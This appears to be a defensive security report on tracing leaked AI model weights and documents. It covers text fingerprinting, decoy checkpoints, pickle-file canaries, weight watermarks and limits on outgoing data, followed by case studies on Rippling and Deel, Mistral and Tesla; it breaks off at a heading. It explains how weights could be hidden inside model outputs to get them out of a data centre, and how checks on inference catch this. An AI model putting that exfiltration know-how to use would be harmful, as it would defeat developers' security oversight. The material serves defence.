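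The values of d in the last two rows apply to large groups, so a code against just two people may need more marks than those rows show.

A 500-word memo is far too short to carry 270 bits. It has about 670 tokens, which would hold 29 bits at Xu and colleagues' rate, and 270 bits would take around 4,700 words. An editor encoding one or two bits per sentence would need 135 to 270 sentences. Letter shapes could fit 270 marks into a few lines, but retyping removes them. Reducing the number of recipients hardly helps. With 50 recipients instead of 3,000, the code still needs 182 marks, because its length depends on the logarithm of the number of recipients but on the square of the number of colluders.

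Rewriting also breaks the marking assumption, because it changes text that is the same in all the colluders' copies. According to *The Blob* (2020), the code must be four times as long if colluders can erase half of the marks they can't see.

If everyone in a team or compartment receives the same version, they can't find the marks by comparing copies with each other, but a leaked copy can then be traced only to the group.

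### False details in recipes and safety documents

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend altered training recipes, which are marks in facts. For example, one team's copy of a recipe might give the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, as 0.0004 instead of 0.0003. If 50 researchers read the altered copy and each has a 2 per cent chance of wasting a $100,000 run on it, the expected loss is $100,000, whether or not anyone leaks. These figures are invented, but the expected loss grows with the number of honest readers.

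Internal AI assistants that quote the altered recipe spread the error further, and an agent that sets up experiments may use the false value before any engineer sees it. If the company trains an internal model on its own documents, the model may repeat the false value long after the security team has deleted the file.

Even a small change to a safety document can reverse a decision. For example, a company might require extra safeguards if a model helps with a dangerous task in at least 5 of 100 tests. If the true result is 6 and a marked copy says 4, its reader may approve a release that should have waited. Two members of a review committee could also disagree without knowing that their copies have different numbers.

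The company could vary only harmless details, such as the order of unrelated steps, the name of a variable, or the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). It would leave test results and safety limits unchanged and keep an unmarked master copy for making decisions.

Putting the mark in variable names or the random seed avoids most of the harm but makes the mark easier to lose. A competitor that adapts a stolen recipe to its own software will probably rename the variables and pick a new seed, since nothing depends on them. It is more likely to keep the learning rate, but the company can't safely falsify that value.

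Tests on code by Fernandez and colleagues show that technical material leaves little room for hidden marks. They asked language models to rewrite short programming exercises with a hidden mark, then checked whether the programs still worked. In one configuration, 71 per cent of the programs rewritten by an eight-billion-parameter model worked, and the detector found the mark in only 29 per cent of those. With a model nearly nine times larger, 90 per cent of the programs worked, but the detector found the mark in almost none. Longer programs would carry more marks, so the results could be better for the code of a whole training system.

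A company could also give recipients different true details. One copy of a report might mention the day an experiment started, while another mentions the building where the team met. These details can survive paraphrase and don't mislead anyone, but a leaker may well find them too dull to pass on. The method is less suitable for safety findings, where leaving something out can be as harmful as changing it.

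### From a marked copy to a person

Raz and colleagues calculate that a random string would match one of 10 million registered identifiers with a probability below 3 in 10³². An accidental match is therefore practically impossible, but a match doesn't show that the named recipient leaked the copy. If the recipient had forwarded the file to four colleagues, and nothing else distinguished the five people, the chance that the recipient was the leaker would be 20 per cent. Shared accounts and printouts left on desks cause the same problem.

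Someone who suspects that documents carry marks may also leak a colleague's copy on purpose. The leaked text would match that colleague's copy exactly, and a better code would make the false evidence more convincing. Whoever issues the copies could frame a recipient even more easily, because they can produce any recipient's version and leak it themselves.

*Lime* (2014), a study of tracing leaked data among parties who don't fully trust each other, discusses protocols that guard against a dishonest sender. The sender splits the document into parts and prepares two versions of each. A cryptographic method called oblivious transfer lets the recipient obtain one version of each part without the sender learning which. The recipient also sends back a commitment, a sealed record of its choices, which can later identify the copy. The recipient must also be able to detect a sender who puts the same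 mark in both versions of a part.

An AI developer could more simply ask an outside firm to issue the copies and keep the list, but it would then have to trust that firm. After a match, investigators should find out who could open the copy and whether its recipient forwarded or printed it. A second marked document can also help. If the recipient forwarded the first document to a colleague who leaked it, but didn't forward the second, a leak of the second should match the colleague's own copy. But if the leaker regularly uses the recipient's account, both leaks will match the innocent recipient's copies.

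## Tests of decoy and marked model weights

Nobody can retype or paraphrase a terabyte of model weights, so a copy-specific mark is more likely to survive in a stolen model than in a leaked memo. Researchers have put different marks in thousands of copies of one model and have read such marks after further training and compression. But a company can read a mark only if it obtains the leaked copy or can query it, and it can do neither if the thief runs the model in private. A decoy checkpoint or a beacon could give an earlier warning, though no published experiment seems to show how often either would catch a thief.

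### Decoy checkpoints

A thief looking through a storage server first sees file names, sizes and dates. The size of a weights file is easy to check because it roughly equals the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each needs a terabyte, so a 600-gigabyte file labeled as that model would look wrong. A decoy's name should follow the team's usual pattern, and its folder should contain what a real training run leaves behind, such as configuration files, logs and earlier checkpoints. These details would probably satisfy an outsider, but a researcher might look up the run in the team's experiment records or remember that nobody ran it.

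The best location for a decoy depends on whom the company wants to catch. A decoy on a server that no employee may use, as in RAND's example, is mainly useful for catching outsiders. To catch an insider who copies a whole folder, the company has to put the decoy among the real checkpoints, which causes more false alarms.

If reading the file triggers the alert, it matters little whether the decoy loads as a model. It matters more if the thief first inspects a sample on another system. Random bytes would fail even a brief inspection, because many would decode to extremely large numbers, while real weights cluster around zero. Random numbers in the right range would pass that check and load, but the model would output gibberish.

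The company could make a decoy that answers questions by renaming a model that anyone can download, but a thief might recognise it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a way of comparing models by their internal computations, which scored fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 (versions trained further on new data) as almost identical to the original. Renaming one of the company's own older models avoids this problem but gives the thief something of value.

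The company also has to choose which action triggers the alert. Nobody has published false-alarm rates for these triggers, so the last column is inferred from how such systems work.

| Trigger | Whom it would catch | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the folder | Anyone browsing | Search indexes, curious colleagues |
| Reading the start of the file | Someone checking the model's structure | Programs that catalogue or evaluate new checkpoints |
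| Reading most of the file | Someone copying it | Backups |
| Requesting the decryption key | Someone who wants readable weights | Few, mainly automated evaluations |

RAND recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a separate system, which makes the last trigger, a request for the key, possible. Backup software can copy an encrypted file without its key, so a request for the key is better evidence that somebody wants the contents. This trigger would miss a thief who takes the encrypted file and hopes to get the key later.

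If the company also follows RAND's advice to stop even authorised users from reading the weights directly, any attempt to read the decoy breaks a rule, so an alert is stronger evidence of wrongdoing. An insider who extracts the real weights through a permitted interface would never encounter the decoy.

At an assumed storage price of $25 per terabyte a month, a one-terabyte decoy costs $300 a year, and a believable series of 20 checkpoints costs $6,000 a year. A company can avoid most of that cost by using a sparse file, which appears to be one terabyte but takes up almost no disk space. Anyone who reads the file will find only zeros, but reading it sets off the alert. Staff time probably costs more than storage, because someone has to keep the decoys' names and dates plausible as the team moves on to new models.

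Most published research on honeypots for AI models, including the earlier designs that *Let Them Steal* (2026) reviews, deals with people who copy a model by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers, rather than with leaks of the weights. The case for decoy checkpoints therefore rests on RAND's recommendation, which many experts doubted, and on the experiments with decoy files on ordinary computers.

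### A beacon in a model file

A decoy checkpoint raises the alarm on the company's own server. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* demonstrates a file that can also do so after a thief has taken it. The method uses a weakness in pickle, a format in which the programming language Python saves objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can make Python run any code. Attackers exploit this by hiding malicious code in models that other people download. NVIDIA's security researchers turned it into a beacon:

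1. Thinkst's canary service generates an internet hostname that nobody has any other reason to look up.
2. A script adds code to the model file that makes a computer look up that hostname.
3. The company puts the file where authorised users are unlikely to open it.
4. When somebody loads the model, their computer looks up the hostname, and Thinkst alerts the company.

The model works as it did before, so the thief sees nothing unusual. The company can use the beacon in a decoy that nobody should load, or in a real model to track where people use that model. NVIDIA expects few false positives from well-placed canaries, but reports no counts of alerts or false alarms. The demonstration shows that the technique works on a connected computer, but not how often a thief would load the file on one.

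The technique does not work with safetensors, a newer format for model weights. A safetensors file contains only a list of the blocks of weights, with the name, shape and position of each, followed by the numbers, so loading it runs no code. NVIDIA prefers such formats and offers the beacon to organisations that still have reasons to use pickle. Since 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, has also blocked arbitrary code in model files by default.

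A frontier developer would be unwise to return to pickle just to plant a beacon, because that would leave its researchers more exposed to malicious files. A single pickle file among hundreds in safetensors format would also look suspicious. The company could instead put the canary beside the weights, for example as a fake storage password in a configuration file or as a beacon in one of the short programs that come with a model. That works only if the thief also takes those files and uses them on an internet-connected computer. A thief who already knows the model's architecture does not need them.

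### Two ways to read a mark

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to put a watermark in a network's parameters, which is another word for its weights. They added a term to the training process that nudged some of the weights until they encoded 256 bits. To read bit number j, the owner multiplies each of those weights, wᵢ, by a secret number, Xⱼᵢ, and adds up the results:

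bⱼ = 1 if Σ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

An image classifier with a mark in its weights misclassified 7.97 per cent of test images, compared with 8.04 per cent for an unmarked version, so the mark did not measurably reduce its accuracy. The mark remained intact after fine-tuning and after researchers removed 65 per cent of the parameters. The researchers also suggested giving each recipient a different mark.

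Reading such a mark requires the stolen file, but Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) developed one that can be checked without it. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, they trained image classifiers to give particular wrong answers to a secret set of inputs. An owner who suspects an online service is running a stolen model can submit those inputs and count how many of the expected wrong answers it returns.

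*DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) was the first method to put a separate mark in each user's copy of a model. Its main code supported 31 users. When up to five of them averaged their copies to blur the marks, the method identified all of them and accused nobody else. It was tested only on models that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and every copy needed its own round of training, which would be expensive for a large language model.

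Newer methods avoid that expense. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a method for marking models that consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. PPMoE uses 16 secret prompts. For each prompt, the researchers trained four small sets of changes to the weights, called adapters. Each adapter makes the router choose a different expert when it receives that prompt. A recipient's copy contains one of the four adapters for each prompt, so 64 adapters are enough for 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, different copies.

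An investigator who has the leaked file subtracts the original weights and works out which adapters make up the difference. In the tests, the calculation gave a value above 0.9998 for adapters in the copy and about 0.0001 for the others. If the investigator can only question the model, they send 128 queries containing the secret prompts and compare the answers with those expected from different combinations of adapters. This method identified all 16 adapters in 234 of 240 trials.

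Training the adapters took one to two hours on a single AI chip for the two models that Liu and colleagues timed. Producing another marked copy then took at most 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer. A frontier model would take longer because it is larger than the five models they marked, which had at most about 30 billion parameters.

### What the marks can carry and survive

Marking methods can produce more than enough different marks for any list of recipients. Liu and colleagues generated marks for 10,000 recipients and identified every copy from its parameters in ten separate trials. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) describes a method that switches each of 28 marks on or off, which allows over 268 million different copies without retraining. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) presents another method that needs no retraining and gives each user a unique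 key, which the owner can recover from the parameters.

False matches are harder to assess. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained a model to give secret answers to secret questions. They picked each answer at random from k candidates that the model considered possible but unlikely. If an owner asks M of these questions and claims a match when more than m answers fit, the chance of a false match with an unrelated model is at most

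exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²).

Their main experiments used k = 3. With 200 questions and a threshold of 100 matching answers, the limit is about 1 in 67,000. Reaching that threshold is strong evidence that a model came from the owner, but it identifies a recipient only if each recipient's copy contains different questions. Liu and colleagues found no false matches in unmarked models, but they tested only the five originals, too few to establish a low false-match rate.

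Some methods plant nothing and rely on a model's natural features, like the comparison that recognised versions of Llama 2. *SEAL* (2025) points out that these methods can't distinguish a stolen copy from a legitimate one, because both have the same features. SEAL instead embeds a signature of, for example, 64 or 256 bits.

Marking a model can lower its quality, and the loss varies. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 question-and-answer pairs into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. An earlier design that paired ordinary English questions with random answers noticeably damaged the model beyond 256 pairs. Copies marked with PPMoE kept 96.9 per cent of the original models' accuracy on average, a loss Liu and colleagues call negligible. However, one model's score on a coding test fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent, and another's on a reading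 test fell from 45.7 to 38.3. A customer paying for a frontier model would notice drops of that size. Other scores rose, so part of the variation may be chance.

People who obtain a model often change it, whether or not they want to remove a mark. They may fine-tune it, quantise it (store each weight with fewer bits to save memory) or merge it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights. The table shows how well marks survived these changes.

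| Change to the model | Reading with access to the parameters | Reading from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Liu and colleagues: at least 98% of the mark | Nasery and colleagues: over 60% of 8,192 secret pairs |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | Liu and colleagues: all of it | Liu and colleagues: at least 84% |
| Removing the least-used quarter of the experts | Liu and colleagues: all of it | Liu and colleagues: at least 71% |

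Methods that rely on answers vary greatly in how well they survive further fine-tuning. *DNF* (2026) compares several after two more rounds, each on 5,000 examples. One earlier method, HashChain, lost every secret answer, while another, which uses questions made of rare tokens, kept them all. Ordinary training hardly affects these tokens, but the questions look odd, so whoever runs the stolen model can filter them out.

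Merging also gave mixed results. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports a test in which a small model was merged with a close relative in different proportions. The paper's own method still separated the owner's model from others perfectly, while a rival method did no better than guessing. Both methods check ownership but don't identify a particular copy.

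A determined thief could attack the weights harder than these tests did. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for 300 steps of two examples each, 600 in all. They also assume that the thief can't afford to train a new model on the stolen model's answers, which is reasonable for a small company that wants free software but not for a state agency or a rival developer. Their marks do use a collusion-resistant code, however, and with 10,000 recipients the standard version identified every member of groups of up to five who averaged their copies.

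### Who would hold a marked copy

AI researchers usually share one copy of a model on a server, so a mark in its weights can't be used to identify which researcher leaked it. RAND recommends such sharing at security level 3, with weights kept in a few central locations and employees unable to make another copy themselves.

A developer can put a different mark in each copy of the weights it sends to partners, customers and data centres. A developer with four data centres, three cloud partners and five customers who run the model on their own machines needs 12 marks, which fit in four bits. PPMoE was designed for such customers, and the paper cites the leak of a Mistral model by a customer's employee. In a case like that, the mark would identify the organisation but not the employee.

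In theory, a company could give each researcher a slightly different version of the shared model by adding a personal set of adapters. Two researchers who ran the same experiment could then get different results and waste days looking for the reason. In the tests of PPMoE, about 5 per cent of the router's choices changed on ordinary prompts. A marked copy would also differ slightly from the model that passed safety testing, so the company would have to test marked copies as well or show that the differences don't matter.

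Marks could work better for the few employees who are allowed to copy the full weights. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every such copy and that the company record it. If each approved copy got a new mark, the company could match a leaked copy to its entry in that record, with a date, a purpose and a short list of names.

The unmarked original remains a weakness. Liu and colleagues assume that only the owner can access it, which makes sense when the suspects are customers. But an insider at the developer may be able to take the original, which has no mark to trace. As with marked documents, an insider who can produce the marked copies could also frame a recipient.

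### The thief who keeps the model private

*Fool's Gold* (2026), which describes models trained to give false information once somebody removes their safeguards, states that released weights send no telemetry (automatic reports on their use). A stolen model likewise doesn't report back to its owner, who has to find the copy before examining it.

Researchers who design marks assume that the owner will be able to obtain or query the suspect model. Liu and colleagues expect the owner to obtain the file through a court order or on the grey market, or to query a public service that runs it. Nasery and colleagues assume that whoever holds the model offers it publicly. These assumptions fit a customer who breaks a licence to make money, or a leaker who posts the weights online, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA within days of its release to approved researchers.

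Even an excellent mark would not reveal a theft if nobody outside sees the stolen model's answers. An intelligence service has no reason to let strangers question the model, and can run it on its own computers to write malicious software or analyse documents. A rival developer can study the weights in private and use what it learns in its own model.

Once a marked copy appears in public, the owner can't take it back, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it. The owner may still be able to use the mark as evidence in court or as grounds for ending a contract with a careless partner.

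### What limits on outgoing data add

A limit on outgoing data restricts the loss even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose an insider starts copying a one-terabyte model, and a decoy in the same folder sets off an alert immediately. Over a 10-gigabit-a-second connection, the copy is complete in about 13 minutes, probably before an analyst has identified the account's owner. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, the insider would have 29 megabytes after three days, or about 0.003 per cent of the model. The limit also works against insiders who never touch a decoy and spies who never publish what they steal.

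The protection that access quotas provide depends heavily on the exact figures. RAND suggests, as an alternative way to divide up access, that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the file were enough. The combined quotas would let out 60 per cent of the model's size in a year, whereas RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1 per cent a year.

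Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits do disrupt some researchers' work, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights. RAND proposes that these researchers work on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

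Servers that answer customers are harder to restrict. RAND's example for level 4 is a yearly cap on all data leaving a protected installation, set at 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 137 megabytes a day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of the data centres that serve language models. Someone who controls such a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers.

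They propose checking the answers on a separate, trusted server. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but it produces nearly the same text when run again with the same random seed. The trusted server repeats the calculation and measures how likely each word was. Hiding data in the answers requires unlikely word choices, which the check can detect. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the amount of data that could be smuggled out undetected by a factor of more than 200, with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take over 200 days instead of about one.

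This method detects theft, but it also acts much like a limit, because the thief must either go slowly or risk discovery. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a team can intervene in a theft that takes days or weeks, and that a model may be obsolete by the time a thief has spent years collecting it. The most dangerous theft is a very fast one, in which, for example, 10,000 servers each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. A limit on each server would do little to stop this, so the company also needs a limit on the total sent by all servers.

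Limits on outgoing data don't protect algorithmic insights, which are small enough to get out within minutes. They also don't stop people who are allowed to make full copies, or someone who carries a disk out of the building. Canaries might partly fill these two large gaps, through an alert on a decoy recipe or a mark in each approved copy, though both have limits.

A decoy checkpoint can also test the limits themselves. At level 4, RAND recommends that the protected installation contain software that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet. The company could have that software also try to send out a decoy. If the decoy reaches the internet, the company has found a gap without losing any real weights.

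## Cases in which planted material exposed a leak

Outside experiments, planted material has also exposed leaks in a few disputes that became public. In the two cases with detailed court records, the people who planted the material already suspected someone and used it to confirm their suspicion. A third case involves the weights of an AI model, but the model's developer hasn't disclosed whether its mark helped identify the leaker.

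### Rippling's empty channel

Rippling and Deel sell competing software for payroll and human resources. In March 2025 Rippling sued Deel in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that Deel had paid Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager in Rippling's Dublin office, to pass on confidential information. Deel denies this, and no court has yet ruled on the claim.

According to Rippling's summary of its complaint, *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025), O'Brien searched the company's Slack more than 6,000 times in about four months and searched for "Deel" an average of 23 times a day. He also read sales and customer channels that had nothing to do with his job. Readers of the complaint noted in *Rippling sues Deel over spying* (2025), an online discussion, that Rippling could reconstruct this because it logged every search,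 message and channel visit under the user's name.

Yona recounts in *Lawsuit Over Corporate Espionage Sounds Like a Raw 'Deel'* that Rippling opened an internal investigation after Deel contacted its employees using details that weren't public. Then, in February 2025, a reporter working on a story about Deel and Russian sanctions approached Rippling with some of its own Slack messages. Rippling checked who had been searching for the relevant words, which led it to O'Brien.

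In Rippling's *New Evidence Shows Deel CEO Alex Bouaziz and Top Leadership Personally Directed* (2025), a summary of its amended complaint, the company alleges that on 6 November 2024 O'Brien opened a sales channel containing a message about a business that was thinking of leaving Deel for Rippling. That afternoon, Deel's chief executive sent the business a WhatsApp message. Its founder told Rippling's sales team about the WhatsApp message on 19 November and asked the next day how Deel could have known "in real time". If the allegation is right, Rippling had a good lead more than three months before it set its trap.

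One of O'Brien's searches looked like a response to bait, although no one had planted the name he searched for. According to a commenter's summary of the complaint, he searched Slack for a small company's name a week before a news article mentioned it. The reporter had already been questioning Deel when he searched, and no one else at Rippling had searched for the name. O'Brien could have learned it elsewhere, but Deel was an obvious possible source.

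Rippling then set a trap to find out whether O'Brien was working for Deel:

1. It created a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and left it empty.
2. Its general counsel sent a letter to three people: Deel's chairman, who was also its finance chief; its head of US legal affairs; and a lawyer at an outside firm. The letter mentioned the channel and implied that it contained messages Deel would find embarrassing.
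3. Rippling watched its logs. Within hours, O'Brien searched for the channel and opened it.

### What the search proved

O'Brien was already the main suspect because of the logs, so the letter mainly helped to connect him with Deel. Rippling emphasises that he had never searched for the channel before, but that is weak evidence because the channel was new. The timing is much stronger evidence. Even if O'Brien, who habitually searched for anything about Deel, was bound to find the channel by himself within its first 30 working days, the chance of his doing so on the day the letter arrived would be only about 3 per cent. According to Yona, he also searched for the name of someone who had supposedly posted in the channel, which makes a coincidence even less likely.

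The search couldn't show which recipient had passed on the information, because all three received the same channel name. Rippling could have used a canary trap by giving each recipient a different name, although they might have noticed if they compared letters.

In a later sworn statement, summarised by HR Dive, O'Brien said that Alex Bouaziz, Deel's chief executive, told him to look for the channel. Bouaziz wasn't one of the three recipients, but his father, the chairman, was. Giving each recipient a different channel name might therefore have revealed whose letter the information came from, but not who gave O'Brien the instruction.

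O'Brien also said that Bouaziz wrote again a few minutes later to warn him that the channel might be a trap, but O'Brien had already searched for it. If the warning had come a few minutes earlier, Rippling would have seen no search and learned very little, since neither an innocent employee nor a careful spy would have searched for the channel.

An AI developer could use the same method if it suspected a competitor of directing one of its employees. Its lawyers could mention an invented project in a letter to the competitor about another dispute, and its security team could watch who searched for the project. This works only against an insider who takes instructions. It wouldn't catch a researcher who copies their own project's files before changing jobs, because nobody would tell them to look for the invented project. An intelligence service may direct its spies closely, but it doesn't exchange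 letters with the developer's lawyers, so the developer would need another way to get the project's name to the service.

### The destroyed phone and the confession

Rippling went to the Irish High Court on 12 March 2025 and obtained an order to inspect O'Brien's devices. An independent solicitor served the order on him at the Dublin office two days later. According to Rippling, he locked himself in a bathroom and, when warned that he could be jailed for disobeying the order, said he was willing to take that risk. He reset his phone and left.

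The Irish Times' *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm* (2025) covers the sworn statement that Rippling's lawyers presented to the court on 2 April. O'Brien said he destroyed the phone with an axe on 16 March, on a Deel lawyer's instructions, and put it down a drain at his mother-in-law's house. He later agreed to comply with the court's orders, handed over other devices and gave interviews to Rippling's lawyers.

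O'Brien said in the statement that Bouaziz had suggested in September 2024 that he stay at Rippling and become a spy for €5,000 a month. O'Brien received $6,000 in November through the payment app Revolut, and Bouaziz told him later payments would be in cryptocurrency. Bouaziz gave him terms to search for, and O'Brien sent him screenshots and screen recordings over the messaging app Telegram.

The judge said O'Brien had "blatantly" breached the order but saw no purpose in punishing him, because he had since taken genuine steps to put things right (The Irish Times, *Rippling spy who destroyed phone with axe avoids court sanction*, 2025).

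### Deel's denial and the state of the lawsuit

Deel has consistently denied wrongdoing. In a statement carried by NBC New York, a spokesperson said Rippling was trying to "shift the narrative" after being accused of violating sanctions law in Russia. In April 2025 Deel asked the San Francisco court to dismiss the lawsuit and called the spy story "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg Law's *Deel Says Rippling Suit Based on Whistleblower Activity* (2025). Deel also sued Rippling for defamation.

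Deel presents O'Brien as a whistleblower. Axios' *Deel replies to Rippling's espionage allegations* (2025) notes that he had told the Irish authorities about alleged sanctions violations by Rippling. But in his sworn statement, O'Brien said this report was false and that a Deel lawyer had directed him to make such claims. The case therefore depends partly on which of O'Brien's accounts a court believes.

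In a later court filing, Deel admitted paying O'Brien about $6,000. According to Calcalist's *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations*, Deel described this as a single payment for living expenses while O'Brien prepared to leave Rippling. Deel acknowledged that he had shared materials but said that most went unread and none were sensitive. It also attacked O'Brien's credibility, citing the financial incentives and legal protection in his cooperation agreement with Rippling.

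The search for "d-defectors" is useful evidence because Rippling logged it before O'Brien made any agreement with the company. It shows that information reached him from the letter's recipients, but not whether Deel paid him to spy or he was a whistleblower who happened to be in touch with Deel. Deel now admits to contact and a payment, so the main dispute is over their purpose, which the bait does little to settle. Rippling also designed the trap and controls the logs, so Deel can challenge how it recorded and selected the evidence.

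On 13 February 2026, Judge Charles Breyer allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026) reported that he found Rippling's allegations of racketeering and trade secret theft sufficient. At this stage of a US lawsuit, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the trap caught a spy. In the passages from the written order that Rippling published in *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice*, Breyer refers to Rippling's claims as allegations.

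The Irish proceedings against Deel's executives have moved more slowly. After a High Court judgment in March 2026, Bouaziz will not appear in court there any time soon, according to The Currency's *Deel CEO Alex Bouaziz will not appear in an Irish court*.

On 25 September 2026 Breyer rejected Deel's request to exclude O'Brien's testimony. *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026) reports that O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests, partly by citing his right not to incriminate himself. Breyer found that Deel had avoided efforts to settle the matter and had refused assurances from O'Brien's lawyer that O'Brien would no longer rely on that right. Breyer also declined to revisit the February ruling, sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, and let Deel pursue some claims of false advertising. The rest of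 the case continues in San Francisco.

### Mistral's watermarked model

The public case closest to a leak from a frontier AI developer involves the French company Mistral. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People who tried it soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, responded on X on 31 January, about three days after the upload. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He wrote that the file was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

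Mensch's post established where the model came from and that the file contained some kind of mark. Mensch didn't explain how Mistral had traced the leak to a customer's employee. He also didn't say whether each customer's copy had a different mark, or whether anyone at Mistral had read the mark in the leaked file.

Mistral could have found the source in other ways. It had only a few early customers, so it could have telephoned each of them. Perhaps only one customer had received that version, or the employee had confessed. Even a mark unique to one customer couldn't have shown that the leaker was an employee or was enthusiastic, so Mensch must have had other information or been guessing.

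In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, users speculated about the mark. One asked whether the leaker had escaped the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantised. Neither claimed to speak for Mistral. Quantising doesn't necessarily remove a mark, since some marks have survived it in tests.

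The mark didn't prevent the loss. The discussion's title was Mensch's request that the uploader credit Mistral, and one commenter noted that the company had let the model stay online. Another said that people had already converted the files several times to a format suitable for further training. The damage was limited mainly because Mistral had moved on to better models.

Mistral could confirm the leak within days because the leaker published the model under a name that attracted attention. Mistral would have had nothing to examine if a customer's employee had quietly kept a copy or given one to a competitor. The case is good evidence that an AI company has marked weights it sent to customers, but not that such a mark has ever identified a leaker.

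### Tesla's spaced emails

In October 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that the carmaker Tesla had once identified a leaker through an email sent to all its staff. He said the copies looked identical, but each had a different pattern of one or two spaces between sentences.

This could work in principle, since ten gaps between sentences are enough to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies. But web browsers normally display two spaces in a row as one, so if a news site published the text, readers would see no difference between the copies. Tesla would have needed the page's source code or the email itself to read the pattern, and Musk didn't explain how the company obtained the pattern.

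Ashlee Vance gives a different account in a 2015 biography of Musk. After a letter from a Tesla employee appeared in the press in 2008, Musk pasted the published text into a document, noted the file's size and searched the printer logs for a job of the same size. He found the employee who had printed the letter, and the employee apologised and resigned. The two accounts may concern different leaks. If they concern the same one, at least one of them is incomplete, and ordinary logs may have identified the leaker, although Musk later credited the spaces. Neither account includes documents that would settle the matter.

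The gossip site Valleywag reported that a later attempt failed. Musk sent employees individually altered copies of a message, but an executive then forwarded their copy to the rest of the company. Anyone could then leak that version, which would have pointed to the executive instead of the leaker.

The Tesla executive ruined the trap by forwarding an email for an ordinary reason. Tesla could have warned its executives beforehand, but anyone who knows about a trap can give it away. The same accident could easily happen at an AI developer, where staff paste messages into shared channels and internal assistants summarise them for colleagues. Before accusing anyone, the company should at least search its own systems for other copies of the leaked version.

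### Coleen Rooney's false stories

An English court examined a barium meal in detail in *Vardy v Rooney* (2022), a libel case. Coleen Rooney, a television personality married to the footballer Wayne Rooney, had a private Instagram account for people she trusted. Stories from the account kept appearing in *The Sun*, a tabloid, and she came to suspect Rebekah Vardy, the wife of another footballer, Jamie Vardy.

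Coleen Rooney blocked everyone except Rebekah Vardy's account from seeing her Instagram stories, posts that normally disappear after 24 hours. Over about five months she posted several false stories. *The Sun* then published articles about three of them: a trip to Mexico to choose the sex of a baby, a planned return to television, and a flooded basement. Rooney kept screenshots showing that only one account had viewed the posts. In October 2019 she described the trap publicly and wrote that the leaks came from "Rebekah Vardy's account".

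Vardy sued for libel. The evidence from Instagram showed which account had been used to view the false stories, but somebody else could have been using it. In a preliminary ruling in November 2020, Mr Justice Warby held that ordinary readers would take Rooney's post to mean that Vardy herself had repeatedly leaked private information. Rooney therefore had to prove Vardy's personal involvement, which the trap had not established.

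Rooney's defence succeeded in July 2022, when Mrs Justice Steyn found her accusation substantially true. The judge concluded that Vardy's agent, Caroline Watt, had probably passed the information to *The Sun*, and that Vardy had known of this, condoned it and taken an active part. The judge's findings covered several genuine posts as well as planted ones, including those about the baby and the basement.

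The judge, Mrs Justice Steyn, relied heavily on WhatsApp messages between Vardy and Watt. After Rooney complained publicly that someone she trusted was selling stories, Watt told Vardy that she herself was responsible. Much of the correspondence was missing because Vardy's copy had been lost and Watt's phone had ended up in the North Sea. Steyn found it likely that both losses were deliberate.

The false stories narrowed the search to one account, and the messages then linked two people to the leaks. An investigator who relied only on the false stories might have wrongly accused Vardy of sending the stories herself, or blamed her for what an assistant had done without her knowledge. An AI developer faces the same problem with shared accounts, and increasingly with software agents that act under an employee's name.

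Rooney's accusation was also expensive to defend, even though it was true. The lawsuit lasted just over two years, and the judge later ordered Vardy to pay 90 per cent of Rooney's legal costs. A company can reduce the risk of a similar lawsuit by investigating privately before it names anyone.

### How the cases compare

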